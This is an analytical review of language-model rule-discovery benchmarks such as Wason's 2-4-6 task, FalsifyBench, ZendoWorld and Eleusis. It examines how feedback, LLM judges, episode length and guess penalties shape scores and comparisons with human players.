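| Same number of blue and red pieces | 7/10 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| At least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid | 5/10 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| An odd number of flat wedges | 5/10 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| **Total** | **73%** | **40%** | **33%** | **63%** |

Terra's results suggest that much of its shortfall comes from reading the images. It never found "all three shapes present" from pictures but always found it from descriptions, and the same happened with the yellow piece on a cheesecake. With descriptions, it won 63% of its games, fairly close to people's 73%. The last two rules, however, were hard for people too, and the prompted agent won few or none of those games with either pictures or descriptions.

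With only five games per cell, individual results can be misleading. Terra found the rule "the same number of blue and red pieces" more often from images than from exact descriptions, a difference that is probably due to chance.

The human figure is also a rough estimate. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers from their own institution, who may be better at logic puzzles than most people. Five participants played all six games and supplied half the data, while four played only one. Participants first completed a full guided game and received written tips, including the good advice to change one feature at a time when choosing tests. They then took 10 to 40 minutes per game, while the models ran at a low reasoning setting.

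## Feedback on tests and guesses, and how answers are checked

ZendoWorld's engineered agent could win with random scenes partly because it received a correction after every wrong guess. How much a player must discover by experiment depends on the game's feedback. All the games give feedback on tests, but they treat guesses very differently, and the number game by Jhaveri and colleagues is the strictest.

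| Game | Reply to a guess | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number game (2026) | None | None |
| Wason's task (1960) | Right or wrong | None, apart from time |
| FalsifyBench | Right or wrong | One of 20 turns |
| Eleusis | Right or wrong | Two points |
| ZendoWorld | Right, or a counterexample | One of 30 places for labelled scenes |

Two of the games set a condition for getting a guess checked. In ZendoWorld, a player can guess only after correctly predicting the answer to its latest test. In Eleusis, the model states a tentative rule on every turn but gets a verdict only if it chooses to make that rule a formal guess.

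### What a verdict is worth

In the number game, a player whose guess is too narrow can run 45 confirmatory tests without any sign of a mistake. In the other four games, the player can state the guess and learn from the verdict that it is wrong, without running a disconfirmatory test.

A guess works like a test that only one rule can pass, so the value of the verdict follows from the formula for expected information gain. Take the four equally likely rules used earlier: A (even numbers rising by two), B (all even), C (ascending) and D (equal gaps). A player who guesses A has a one in four chance of being right and otherwise still has three rules to choose from. The odds are the same for testing 1-5-20, which only C allows, so the guess and the test each give 0.81 bits.

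When all the rules are equally likely, the verdict on a guess gives on average 1 bit of information if two rules remain, 0.47 bits if ten remain and 0.08 bits if a hundred remain, so guessing is a slow way to search a long list. But guessing is better than testing 8-10-12, which gives no information because all four rules allow it, while a guess gives 0.81 bits.

Some models in FalsifyBench relied heavily on feedback from their guesses. Llama-4-Maverick averaged 6.92 guesses per game and solved about a third of its games, so about 6.6 guesses per game were wrong. It had at most 13 turns left for tests, and only 18% of its tests refuted its current guess, which is at most about two per game. Most of its refutations therefore came from verdicts on guesses. Bertolazzi and colleagues call repeated guessing a passive strategy, and their conclusive falsification rate excludes it because the rate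 covers only test turns. By contrast, GLM-5 averaged 0.97 guesses per game and solved 58% of its games, so it made a wrong guess in fewer than half of its games.

Stronger models also benefited from verdicts. In the game about sense organs described earlier, GPT-5.2-Chat guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors" on turn 4, which fitted every answer so far. The verdict was "incorrect", and two turns later the model tried "heart, kidney, lung" and found that the category was wider. Under the rules of the number game, it would have had no indication that it should keep looking.

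However, telling someone only that a guess is wrong doesn't show whether it was too narrow or too broad. This may partly explain why Wason's students so often went on testing triples that fitted a rule he had just rejected. Among the students whose first announcement was wrong, those who succeeded on their second had tended to test more widely. These ten students had an average I:C ratio of 0.50, compared with 0.19 for the other twelve.

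Comparing scores across these games can't show how much verdicts help, because the rules and most of the models differ too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a cleaner design on other kinds of benchmark, and the same design would work for rule discovery. It runs each model on the same tasks under two conditions, with five attempts in each. In one condition the model reads only "Your answer has been saved" after each submission, and in the other it learns whether the answer was correct.

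### Counterexamples

ZendoWorld picks its counterexamples at random from the scenes on which the guess and the hidden rule disagree. Each counterexample shows the player whether the guess wrongly excludes or wrongly includes a scene, which a verdict of right or wrong alone would not.

A counterexample can carry more than one bit because it is one of many possible items, rather than one of two answers. Suppose a player guesses A, the rule is C, and the game replies with 3-17-40. Only C allows this triple, so the player now knows the rule. If the game draws its counterexamples at random from whole numbers between −99 and 100, and the player knows this, guessing A is worth about 1.9 of the 2 bits, compared with 0.81 for the verdict alone and 1 for the best yes-or-no test.

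Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, compared several kinds of feedback on one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, as it wrote regular expressions (patterns that define a set of text strings). The model solved 5 of 30 tasks on its first attempt. With up to four attempts, it solved 8 when it was simply asked to correct itself and 7 when it was told only how many hidden checks had failed. It solved 27 when it was shown up to two strings that its pattern wrongly accepted and up to two that it wrongly rejected.

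This is strong evidence that a model can use counterexamples much better than bare verdicts, but the task isn't quite rule discovery. The model starts with an English description of the target, and its first patterns already passed 71% of the checks on average. Some descriptions are also ambiguous, such as "Contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". Reasoning alone can't determine which reading the target follows, but a counterexample can. The model could also see up to four strings at a time, so one counterexample per wrong guess, as in ZendoWorld, might help less.

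This is a drawback in a benchmark because the player no longer has to find the evidence against its guess. If the rule is "an odd number of upside-down yellow pieces" and the player guesses "exactly one", it doesn't have to think of testing three, because the game will provide a scene that disproves the guess.

If a player receives a counterexample for every wrong guess, it can avoid experimenting altogether. It can guess, use the counterexample to repair the guess, and repeat. Programmers use this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write software automatically, and Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy built their experiment on it. ZendoWorld requires a new scene before each guess, but that scene can be nearly identical to an old one. Up to half of the 28 scenes that a player collects after the two starting ones can be counterexamples. A separate count of the wrong guesses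 that a player refuted with its own scenes would show how well it experiments.

Another solution is to limit the number of counterexamples. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) hide a Python function and ask the model to write an equivalent one. The model starts with ten examples of inputs and outputs, can request the output for inputs of its choice, and can submit a program for checking twice. A failed check returns an input on which the program goes wrong, along with the correct output. Only the first counterexample can help, because the model has no checks left after the second. The model must get any further evidence by choosing inputs itself. The best of 18 models, o3-mini, solved 52.7% of the 1,114 problems when the functions' names were hidden.

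### Stating a guess before every test

Jhaveri and colleagues need a recorded guess before each test to calculate the I:C ratio. This requirement is new, since Wason's students announced a rule only when they felt sure, and it may change how the player behaves.

The requirement could make a model more biased. Since the program deletes the model's reasoning after every turn, the conversation soon consists of one-line rules, triples and answers. A model that has written "the second and third numbers are equal" three times may write it a fourth time just to continue the pattern. But the requirement could also help, because the one-line rules are the only notes the model has, and a model that answers directly has no other chance to work out an idea before it picks a triple.

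The indirect evidence is mixed. FalsifyBench also asks for a hypothesis with every test, and only 24% of GPT-OSS-20B's tests and 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's were confirmatory, so writing down a guess doesn't by itself make a model choose mostly confirmatory tests. But the reasoning models in the number game often stated a rule when they were supposed to propose a triple, which suggests that constantly switching between guesses and tests interferes with choosing tests. Neither study ran a version without required guesses, so the size and direction of the effect of requiring them are unknown.

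The order in which the model writes things also matters. FalsifyBench's prompt lists the three items to test first, then the hypothesis, then the reasoning. Because language models write from left to right, a model that doesn't reason beforehand will normally have chosen its items before it reaches the hypothesis, and may then make up a hypothesis to suit them. In Eleusis, the model gives a short summary of its reasoning, then the card, then the tentative rule. In the number game, the model writes its guess before the triple, so it can't tailor the guess to the test, but the guess is more likely to influence the test.

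Researchers can avoid this trade-off with a model, though not with a person, by copying the conversation at each turn, asking the copy for its current guess, and letting the original continue without seeing the question. Jhaveri and colleagues used part of this method when they returned Qwen3-8B to earlier points in its games and had it guess again. If a model's tests were just as confirmatory when it wasn't asked to guess, the requirement to guess would not be the cause.

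### Deciding whether a stated rule is correct

A player can phrase the same rule in many ways, so a program can't check a guess just by matching its words to the designer's. Jhaveri and colleagues use a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, as the judge. For each guess, it receives the hidden rule, the player's wording, and short notes on which phrasings to accept and which near misses to reject. If the rule is "all even", for example, it should accept "each number is even" and reject "at least one number is even". One of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions by hand, half of them acceptances, and agreed with 198. Agreement was at least 98.5% in all four audits, which covered guesses and tests in the number game and the blicket game.

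Even a small error rate in the judge could matter, because an episode counts as solved if the judge accepts any one of about 45 guesses. If the judge accepted 1% of wrong guesses, and these errors were independent, it would mark as solved more than a third of the episodes in which every guess was wrong. GPT-4o's results suggest that the true rate is much lower. In the 71 episodes it failed at baseline, GPT-4o made more than 3,000 guesses after its first test, and the judge accepted none of them. Many of these were probably repeats, so they amount to fewer separate checks, but false acceptances can't have been common.

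*Playing ZendoWorld* uses a language model to translate the player's guess into the small programming language that defines the hidden rules. Software then rewrites the guess and the hidden rule in a standard form and checks whether they are identical. If the translation fails, a language model judges whether the guess is correct and supplies the counterexample. This happened for 6.3% of the program-search agent's guesses, 5.1% of the prompted agent's and 1.8% of the Bayesian agent's.

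The comparison is exact, but the translation may contain errors. The researchers checked all the game files by hand and found a few errors, including a wrong rule that the system had accepted and correct guesses that it had translated into the wrong program. The second kind of error is especially harmful in a game with counterexamples. The player is told that its correct rule is wrong, and is then shown a scene that fits the rule, because the scene is a counterexample only to the faulty translation. The researchers either reran the game in these cases or cut the record off at the first correct guess.

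Eleusis needs a different method because the accepted cards limit which cards can be accepted later. Hugging Face gives the example of the rule "same colour as the previous card". If the first accepted card is red, the game will accept only red cards from then on, so no card the player could play would distinguish this rule from "red cards only". Counting "red cards only" as a wrong guess would punish the player for not knowing something it had no way to find out.

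The benchmark therefore judges a guess by simulation. A language model turns the guess into code, and a program plays out 100 random continuations from the current position, each up to 40 turns long. At every turn, the program checks whether the guess and the hidden rule agree on all 52 cards, which makes up to 208,000 comparisons. If they always agree, the guess counts as correct. "Red cards only" passes this test. So does "alternate between diamonds and hearts" when the hidden rule is "different suit, same colour", one of the benchmark's actual rules, and the game has already accepted a heart.

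This is fair to the player, but it means a player can give a correct answer without knowing the general rule. A player who believes in "red cards only" would be wrong in a new game that opened with a black card. The number and word games don't need the allowance, since a player can test any triple or set of words at any time.

Simulation can also miss differences that rarely appear. The problem is harder in CodeARC, because no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. Wei and colleagues use two tools that search for an input on which the programs differ, and they count a program as correct if neither tool finds one. In the regular-expression experiment, a similar search found errors that a fixed set of checks had missed. Given up to seven attempts, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced a pattern for each of the 30 tasks that passed all 24 of that task's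 checks. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for strings on which the pattern and the target disagreed, and gave the model up to two chances to fix its pattern. Seven of the 30 patterns still failed.

### When the judge is wrong

In the number game, a program answers the tests and the player never sees the judge's decisions, so the judge's mistakes can affect the reported result but not how the player plays. In FalsifyBench, a language model both answers the tests and judges the guesses, so its mistakes become part of the player's evidence. Each model acts as its own judge, in a separate conversation that contains nothing about earlier turns.

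For each of the 1,200 games, a human annotator checked one answer to a test and one verdict on a guess. Most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. Accuracy can overstate how well a model judges guesses, because most guesses are wrong and a model that always answered "incorrect" would score well. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B's verdicts on guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat on both tasks.

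These errors seem to have had little effect on success. MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano were broadly similar as judges, with kappas between 0.67 and 0.91, but they solved 35%, 58% and 12% of their games. In the regression described earlier, an error in the checked turns multiplied the odds of success by 0.885. For an average model with half of its tests confirmatory, that would lower the chance of success from 47% to 44%. The 95% interval for the log-odds coefficient runs from −0.41 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect.

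Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that checking only two turns per game probably overstates how often the judge was wrong, which would make their result conservative. This is hard to accept. If the judge is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and a game has ten judged turns, then 65% of games contain an error, but checking two turns would find one in only 19% of games. More than half of the games recorded as free of errors would have an error in the other eight turns. The regression would then compare games that had errors with games that mostly had them too, which would push the estimated effect towards zero.

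The effects of the judge's mistakes can also cancel out. If the judge rejects a correct guess, the player has to carry on and may lose, but if it accepts a wrong one, the game ends and the player wins. The regression doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error, so the average effect could be near zero even if each kind has a large effect.

Errors may also do less damage in FalsifyBench than elsewhere because the same model plays and judges, so the two roles probably share the same misconceptions. If a model doesn't classify a neuron as a body part, the judge's wrong answer will match what the player expects. The same answer from a different model might mislead a player that does classify a neuron as a body part. Given the audit results, a simple improvement would be to have GPT-5.2-Chat, the most accurate of the 12 judges, answer for every player. Differences in success would then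 no longer depend on how well each model judges its own game.

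## How episodes end for people and for models

In FalsifyBench, the game ends when the judge accepts a guess, whereas the number game always runs for 45 tests. Jhaveri and colleagues list this in an appendix as one of three differences between their game and Wason's.

| Players | What ends the episode | When they guess | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wason's students | A correct announcement, giving up, or 45 minutes | When "highly confident" | A correct first announcement, or a correct one at any point |
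| Models in the number game | 45 tests | Before every test | A correct guess at any point |
| Models in the word game | A correct guess or 20 turns | When they choose | A correct guess within 20 turns |

Two of these rows have a limit of 45, but the limits aren't equivalent. The 19-year-old student described earlier tried ten triples in 17 minutes. At that pace, she would have tried about 26 in a full 45-minute session. The number game's prompt also leaves out Wason's requests to use few triples and to wait until confident.

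### Any correct guess counts

A model in the number game makes about 45 guesses and needs only one of them to be right. If each guess independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n guesses is right is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each guess has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 10% with five guesses and about 60% with 45. No student in Wason's study announced more than five guesses.

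Real guesses aren't independent. A model that repeats the same wrong guess 45 times has only one chance of being right, which may be why GPT-4o solved nothing after its first test. The scoring therefore favours models that vary their guesses. This could explain some of the correlation between the I:C ratio and success, because a player whose guess has just failed a test has to name a new one. A player who runs more disconfirmatory tests may try more different guesses in 45 turns, and some of those will be right by luck. Counting the different guesses in each episode would show how much this matters.

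Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of its episodes. A constant 2.6% chance of success on each guess after the first would be enough to produce that score, but the episodes it solved after testing would then have taken about 19 tests on average, rather than the roughly 13 they took. These earlier successes suggest that the model was learning from its tests, although a mixture of easy and hard rules would produce the same pattern.

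Jhaveri and colleagues don't report how often a model's last guess was right, which would show whether models keep a correct guess once they have it. No test can contradict a guess that is identical to the rule, so a model has no good reason to drop one. Models may still do so often. When Qwen3-8B replayed the same turn, it repeated its guess 82% of the time. If it kept correct guesses at that rate, its success rate would fall from 21% to about 17%, counting only last guesses.

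Anyone could calculate the real figure from the published outputs, but it would be slightly unfair to the models. The prompt doesn't include the number of turns, so a model has no indication that its last guess is final. It would be better to ask for a final answer after the last test and score that separately.

### The 20% and 72% human baselines

People usually quote a success rate of about 20% for Wason's experiment, which counts only the six students out of 29 whose first announcement was right. If we count everyone who found the rule before the session ended, the rate is 72% (21 out of 29).

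Gemini's 73% is almost the same as the students' 72%, but the two figures measure different things. The students were told after each announcement whether it was right, while Gemini got no such feedback but could make many more guesses. The students all faced the same misleading puzzle, while the models faced 16 rules, some much easier to find. We can't say whether these differences favour the students or Gemini overall. The human figure is also imprecise, since a 95% interval for 21 out of 29 runs from about 54% to 85%.

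The 20% figure is a worse match for the models' success rate because it counts one attempt per student, made after as much testing as the student wanted. The equivalent for a model would be its accuracy the first time it chose to commit to an answer, but models can't make that choice in the number game.

A model makes its first guess before it has tested anything, and the four-rule design limits its success at that point to 25% on average. The students who succeeded on their first announcement had already tried about eight triples, so the students' first announcements are not directly comparable to the models' first guesses.

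The closest human equivalent of a model's first guess is the reason a student wrote beside the first triple. Wason prints the records of three students whose first announced rule was right, and none of them began with the right idea. One wrote that the numbers were even and increased in twos, another that three goes into the second number twice and the third number three times, and the last that they were a continuous series of even numbers. The students who went wrong tended to keep their first idea, and in 18 of the 22 cases the reason for the first triple became at least part of the first rule they announced.

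The written reasons also show how much the scoring affects a person's result. The first of those three students wrote "ascending numbers" beside her seventh triple, 1-17-23, then tried two more ascending triples before announcing the rule. She would have solved the episode after six tests under the number game's scoring, but needed nine under Wason's.

### Average tests before success leave out the failures

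The average number of tests before success covers only solved episodes, so failing difficult episodes can improve a model's average. GPT-4o has the best possible average, zero, although it failed 71 of its 80 episodes.

A simple correction is to count each failure as 45 tests. The average for all 80 episodes is then

(tests in solved episodes + 45 × unsolved episodes) ÷ 80

| Setting | Average for solved episodes | Average for all episodes |
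|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 3.0 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 7.4 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 11.8 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 | 20 |

The correction almost reverses the order, and Gemini now looks much faster than Qwen3-14B.

Unlike the original averages, the corrected averages give some support to the claim that confirmation bias slows discovery. Among the six reasoning settings, those with higher I:C ratios tend to have lower corrected averages. However, the corrected average depends so heavily on the number of failures that it mostly repeats the success rate. It also doesn't distinguish a model that would have succeeded on test 46 from one that would never have succeeded.

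Plotting the share of episodes solved after each number of tests would avoid both problems. It would also make the comparison with people fairer, because readers could see the models' success rate after four or eight tests, about as many as Wason's students ran before their first announcement.

### Unsolved episodes dominate the I:C ratio

Each unsolved episode adds 45 tests to the I:C ratio, far more than most solved ones do. Qwen3-8B with reasoning solved 17 episodes after an average of 10.9 tests and failed 63:

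- Solved episodes: 17 × 10.9 ≈ 185 tests
- Unsolved episodes: 63 × 45 = 2,835 tests
- Share from unsolved episodes: 2,835 ÷ 3,020 ≈ 94%

For Gemini, the same calculation gives 646 tests from 58 solved episodes and 990 from 22 unsolved ones, so 61% of its tests came from unsolved episodes. The next table covers all six reasoning settings at baseline.

| Model | Share of tests from unsolved episodes | I:C, solved | I:C, unsolved | I:C, all |
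|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 91% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | 79% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

In the settings without reasoning, unsolved episodes supplied at least 95% of the tests.

For most models, the overall ratio therefore describes how they test in episodes they fail. QwQ-32B solved half of its episodes, but its overall ratio of 0.36 is much closer to its ratio in failed episodes (0.31) than in solved ones (0.66). Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the overall ratio to about 0.47.

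The weighting also makes stronger models look less biased, because more of their tests come from successful episodes, where the ratio is often higher. This explains only part of the difference between models. In unsolved episodes alone, Gemini still has the highest ratio, and the rank correlation between the ratio and success falls only from 0.66 to 0.54. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six models.

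Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the share of confirmatory tests in each game and then averaging across games, so every game counts equally, however long it lasts. GPT-5.2-Chat averaged 27% by this method. Its 25 lost games lasted 20 turns each and its 75 won games averaged 5.6, so the lost games accounted for more than half of its turns. Pooling all the turns would have raised its confirmatory share to about 36%.

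Wason also limited the problem by averaging individual ratios, especially since he counted only the triples each student wrote before the first announcement. None of the 22 students who went wrong had written more than seven by then. To see how testing changed during a session, he divided each student's triples into fifths and plotted the number of incompatible triples in each fifth. The same graph for the models would show whether confirmatory tests were common from the start or became more common once a model was stuck.

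### Why researchers fix the length

A fixed episode length is easy to automate because the program doesn't have to detect when a model is giving up. It also gives every model the same number of test results. Jhaveri and colleagues also used complete 45-test episodes as training data, including the turns after a correct guess, so 1,600 episodes gave them 72,000 examples.

The fixed length also hides whether each guess was correct. If a game stops at the first correct guess, a player who knows this can infer from each new turn that the previous guess was wrong. To withhold that information, a designer therefore has to fix the length or let the player decide when to stop.

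Another reason to fix the number of steps is fairness. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models in three environments with hidden rules, such as a grid where each of five letters has an unknown effect on the score. Some models submitted their answers too early and others too late, so the researchers ran each environment both with and without a fixed number of steps. Removing the fixed number raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 4 points in two environments but lowered Qwen3-235B's by 6.44 points in the third. These changes are large, given that the best model averaged 14.33 points.

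More steps didn't always help, however. In a simulated genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 71 tool calls when the length was fixed and 12 when it could stop freely, yet it scored slightly better in the second case. A fixed length makes the amount of evidence equal, but it can force a model to keep working after it has stopped learning anything useful.

UltraHorizon accepts only one final answer, so a model can't benefit from repeated guessing as it can in the number game. Jhaveri and colleagues could have kept a fixed episode length without counting an episode as solved if any guess was correct.

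### Studies that give people and models the same game

Several studies have tested people and models with nearly the same procedure. In one, Luo and colleagues gave 33 people the same tools as the models and let them submit when they felt confident. The people averaged 26.52 points, well above the best model's 14.33. They chose when to stop, as the models did in the free setting but not in the fixed one.

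*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) ends episodes more similarly for people and models. Both gather evidence by questioning vision models that can be wrong, and both could stop whenever they liked within 100 rounds. No model ran out of rounds, so the limit didn't affect the results. People asked between 4.8 and 6.4 questions on average, depending on the dataset. Models consistently stopped early with a standard prompt, but a prompt that encouraged them to consider their uncertainty brought them to between 3.6 and 5.3 questions. The number of questions is a result in this design, whereas in the number game it is always 45.

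In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same information, step limits, lives and move history in 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. They counted only people's first attempts, so nobody benefited from having played a game before. The conditions still differed, because the instructions encouraged people to take their time and use pen and paper, while a model lost automatically if it reached its time limit or its cost limit, which was $200 for most runs.

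The scores of people and models are hard to compare directly. Each of the 70 games was won by at least one person, but this doesn't mean that a typical person could win them all. If ten people try a game and each has a 20% chance of winning, there is an 89% chance that at least one will win. Most models had only one run per game. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the eight models that played all 70 games, won 50. If a game counts as won when any of the eight won it, their combined score is 57, which is fairer to compare with the people's 70. Counting a game as won if any person won it raises the score in the same way as counting any correct guess, but here the effect favours people.

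Battleday and colleagues also found that people and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a similar number of steps per level, 49 and 46 on average. They compared only the levels that both had beaten.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 students play each of its games through the same interface as the models. Its main comparison uses the best one, three or five human records, and an appendix gives the average for all students. In one game, some students tested less or stopped testing in later episodes, and the study suggests that the effort of testing may partly explain their lower scores. A fixed episode length would have kept them playing without ensuring that they thought as hard as before.

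### What a matched comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison of people and models in the number game could use 80 people, one for each pairing of a starting triple and a hidden rule. Each person would play only once, because someone who had been misled in one episode would be more careful in the next, whereas a model starts every episode with no memory of the last. Each model would play every pairing several times. The main result would be the average performance of people and of each model, not the best performance.

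People and models would receive the same instructions, including whether to use as few tests as possible. Both would write a guess before each test and not be told whether it was right. They would also need similar notes, because Wason's students could look back at their written reasons and the models can't see their earlier reasoning.

After ten tests, each player would give an answer, and the experimenter would say whether it was right. Players who were wrong could keep testing and give up to four more answers. The share who were right on their first answer could be compared between people and models, and would correspond to Wason's 20%. The share who were right by their last answer would correspond to his 72%. The I:C ratio would use only the first ten tests, so that every episode counted equally.

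Ten tests would take most people between 10 and 20 minutes, judging by the successful students whose records Wason printed. The first stage wouldn't require new model runs if the researchers kept the existing prompt and notes. Because the prompt doesn't mention how long the game is, the first ten tests of a 45-test episode are what the model would have done in a ten-test game. Its next guess could serve as the final answer.

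## Deciding when to commit to an answer

The first rule most of Wason's students announced was wrong, although he had asked them to wait until they felt highly confident. A model in the number game can't commit too soon, because Jhaveri and colleagues make it guess before every test and accept any correct guess. In other games, the model decides when to answer and is penalized for mistakes.

### What Eleusis charges for delay and for errors

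The Eleusis card game sets explicit prices. On each turn, the model sees the accepted and rejected cards, its hand, its reasoning from the last three turns and any wrong guesses it has made. It replies with a card to play, a tentative rule, its confidence in that rule from 0 to 10, and a decision on whether to make the rule a formal guess. A confidence of 7 means a 70% chance of being right. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the score is

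score = 31 − turns taken − 2 × wrong guesses

A model that guesses correctly on turn 10 after one wrong guess scores 31 − 10 − 2 = 19 points. If the score falls to zero, the round ends.

Louapre had 12 models play each of the 26 rules three times with different shuffles, for 78 rounds per model. Hugging Face later extended the results to 15 models, all older than the strongest models of late 2026.

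### The two-thirds threshold

Suppose a model thinks its rule has probability p of being right, and it can guess now or wait a turn. If the rule is right, guessing now saves one point. If the rule is wrong, guessing now costs two. Guessing is therefore worthwhile when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

which gives p > 2/3. Louapre presents this as the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a wrong guess cost c points instead of two, the threshold would be c/(c + 1).

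This derivation treats waiting as a sure way to avoid the penalty, which is true only if the next card is certain to expose a wrong rule. Suppose instead that the next card exposes a wrong rule with probability q, and that the model will guess on the next turn unless this happens. There are three cases to compare:

- The rule is right. Guessing now saves one point.
- The rule is wrong and the next card would have exposed it. Guessing now costs two points.
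- The rule is wrong and the next card would not have exposed it. The model pays two points either way, but by guessing now it learns of the mistake a turn earlier, which is worth about one point.

The average gain from guessing now is then

p − 2q(1 − p) + (1 − q)(1 − p)

and this is positive when p > 1 − 1/(3q). If q is 1, the threshold is two-thirds, as before. If q is 75%, it falls to 56%, and if q is 50%, it falls to 33%. The last term in the formula is the value of the evidence from a wrong guess, which Louapre's derivation leaves out.

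The value of waiting therefore depends on which card the model plays. Suppose the rule is "only red cards" and the model believes it is "only hearts". If the model plays another heart, the game will accept the card under either rule, so the model might as well have guessed. If it plays a diamond, it will find out that it is wrong without the penalty for a wrong guess. A model that plays only cards that fit its guess gains little from waiting when that guess is too narrow.

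A model with only 10% confidence can keep testing for several turns instead of guessing, so the formula doesn't justify a guess at that point. Models also have reason to be more cautious late in a round, because each wrong guess makes the score reach zero two turns sooner. After five wrong guesses, it reaches zero on turn 21.

### Cautious and hasty models

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average score, 17.3 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0, Kimi K2 with 16.2 and GLM 4.7 with 15.6. GPT-5.2 Pro came fifth with about 15, although it solved 97% of its rounds, the highest share of any model. On average, it had the right tentative rule for 4.6 turns before formally guessing it. The table shows how four models lost points.

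| Model | Average score | Points lost to wrong guesses | Points lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 15 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | about 13 | about 2 | about 2 |

Most of the other models were hastier. They typically guessed within about a turn of finding the right rule, but they made more wrong guesses than Louapre's ideal of about one every two rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were the hastiest.

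Louapre's ideal number of wrong guesses is the average a model would make if every guess had exactly a two-thirds chance of being right. A calibrated model that follows the two-thirds threshold should make fewer, because one informative card can raise its confidence from well below the threshold to well above it. But if the right threshold is lower, as it is when cards are unlikely to expose a mistake, more wrong guesses would be acceptable. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to which models are hasty.

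The scoring penalties can outweigh large differences in the ability to find rules. On the most complex quarter of the rules, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 81% of rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 52%, yet Opus had the higher overall score. Different penalties would change the ranking. If the penalty for a wrong guess were ten points and the models played as before, GPT-5.2 Pro would lose about one more point per round, while DeepSeek V3.2 would lose nearly ten more. A laboratory that could easily run another experiment but would be badly harmed by publishing a false result might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2 Pro to every model that outscored it.

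Some of the delay is also reasonable under the existing scoring rules. GPT-5.2 Pro's tentative rule was right during those 4.6 turns, but the model had no confirmation of that. If its confidence was below the threshold for guessing, it was right to keep testing. A fairer measure of excessive caution would count only the turns on which the model's confidence was above the threshold and it still didn't guess.

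### Scoring discovery without commitment

Louapre rescored the same games to separate finding the rule from committing to it. Under this "no-stakes" scoring, every tentative rule counts as a guess, wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the model gets its points as soon as its tentative rule is right. Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 17.0 points to 20.5. GPT-5.2 Pro gains more than six points, the most of any model, and overtakes Opus. Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning each gain less than three points.

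Both hasty and overcautious models can have large gains. In the original set of 12 models, the two with the largest gains were GPT-5.2, which waited too long, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which guessed too often. Telling these problems apart therefore also requires the number of wrong guesses and the delay.

For GPT-5.2 Pro, those two losses total 4.9 points, at least a point less than its gain. The rest of the gain may come from rounds in which the model found the right rule but temporarily dropped it or never announced it. No-stakes scoring gives full credit in both cases, so the rescored figure is an upper estimate of the model's ability to find the rules.

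The rescoring also can't show how the models would play if guessing carried no penalty. They would probably guess on every turn, learn from each verdict and choose different cards. Measuring that would require a separate run without the penalty.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Every model was overconfident to some degree in Louapre's original results. When models reported 80% confidence in a tentative rule, their accuracy was often only about 20%. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated of the 12 models. In the extended set, GPT-5.2 Pro was better still, and at confidence levels 8 and 9 its rules were right slightly more often than its reported confidence implied.

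The 20% figure is a share of reports, not rounds, because the benchmark checks a model's tentative rule on every turn. It doesn't mean that four out of five rounds went wrong once a model was confident. Each of the original models reported a confidence of at least 5 between 664 and 1,219 times in its 78 rounds, so a few bad rounds can supply most of the data. For example, a model might reach 80% confidence in ten rounds. In eight, its rule is right and it guesses at once, ending the round. In each of the other two, it holds one wrong rule after another for 16 turns, reporting 80% every time. The model is right in eight of the ten rounds when it first reaches 80%, but in only 8 of 40 reports, which is 20%.

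Such a model is still badly overconfident, since its confidence should fall after several of its rules have been refuted. But it would need a different remedy from a model whose first confident rule is usually wrong. Publishing accuracy separately for the first confident rule in each round would show which problem is more common.

Many models partly made up for their overconfidence by waiting for more than two-thirds confidence before they guessed. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning guessed almost only at confidence 9 or 10, and that version of Gemini guessed just a third of the time at 9. Most of the others also guessed often at 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 often guessed at 7, which would be close to ideal for a calibrated model but was too low for one that was wrong so often.

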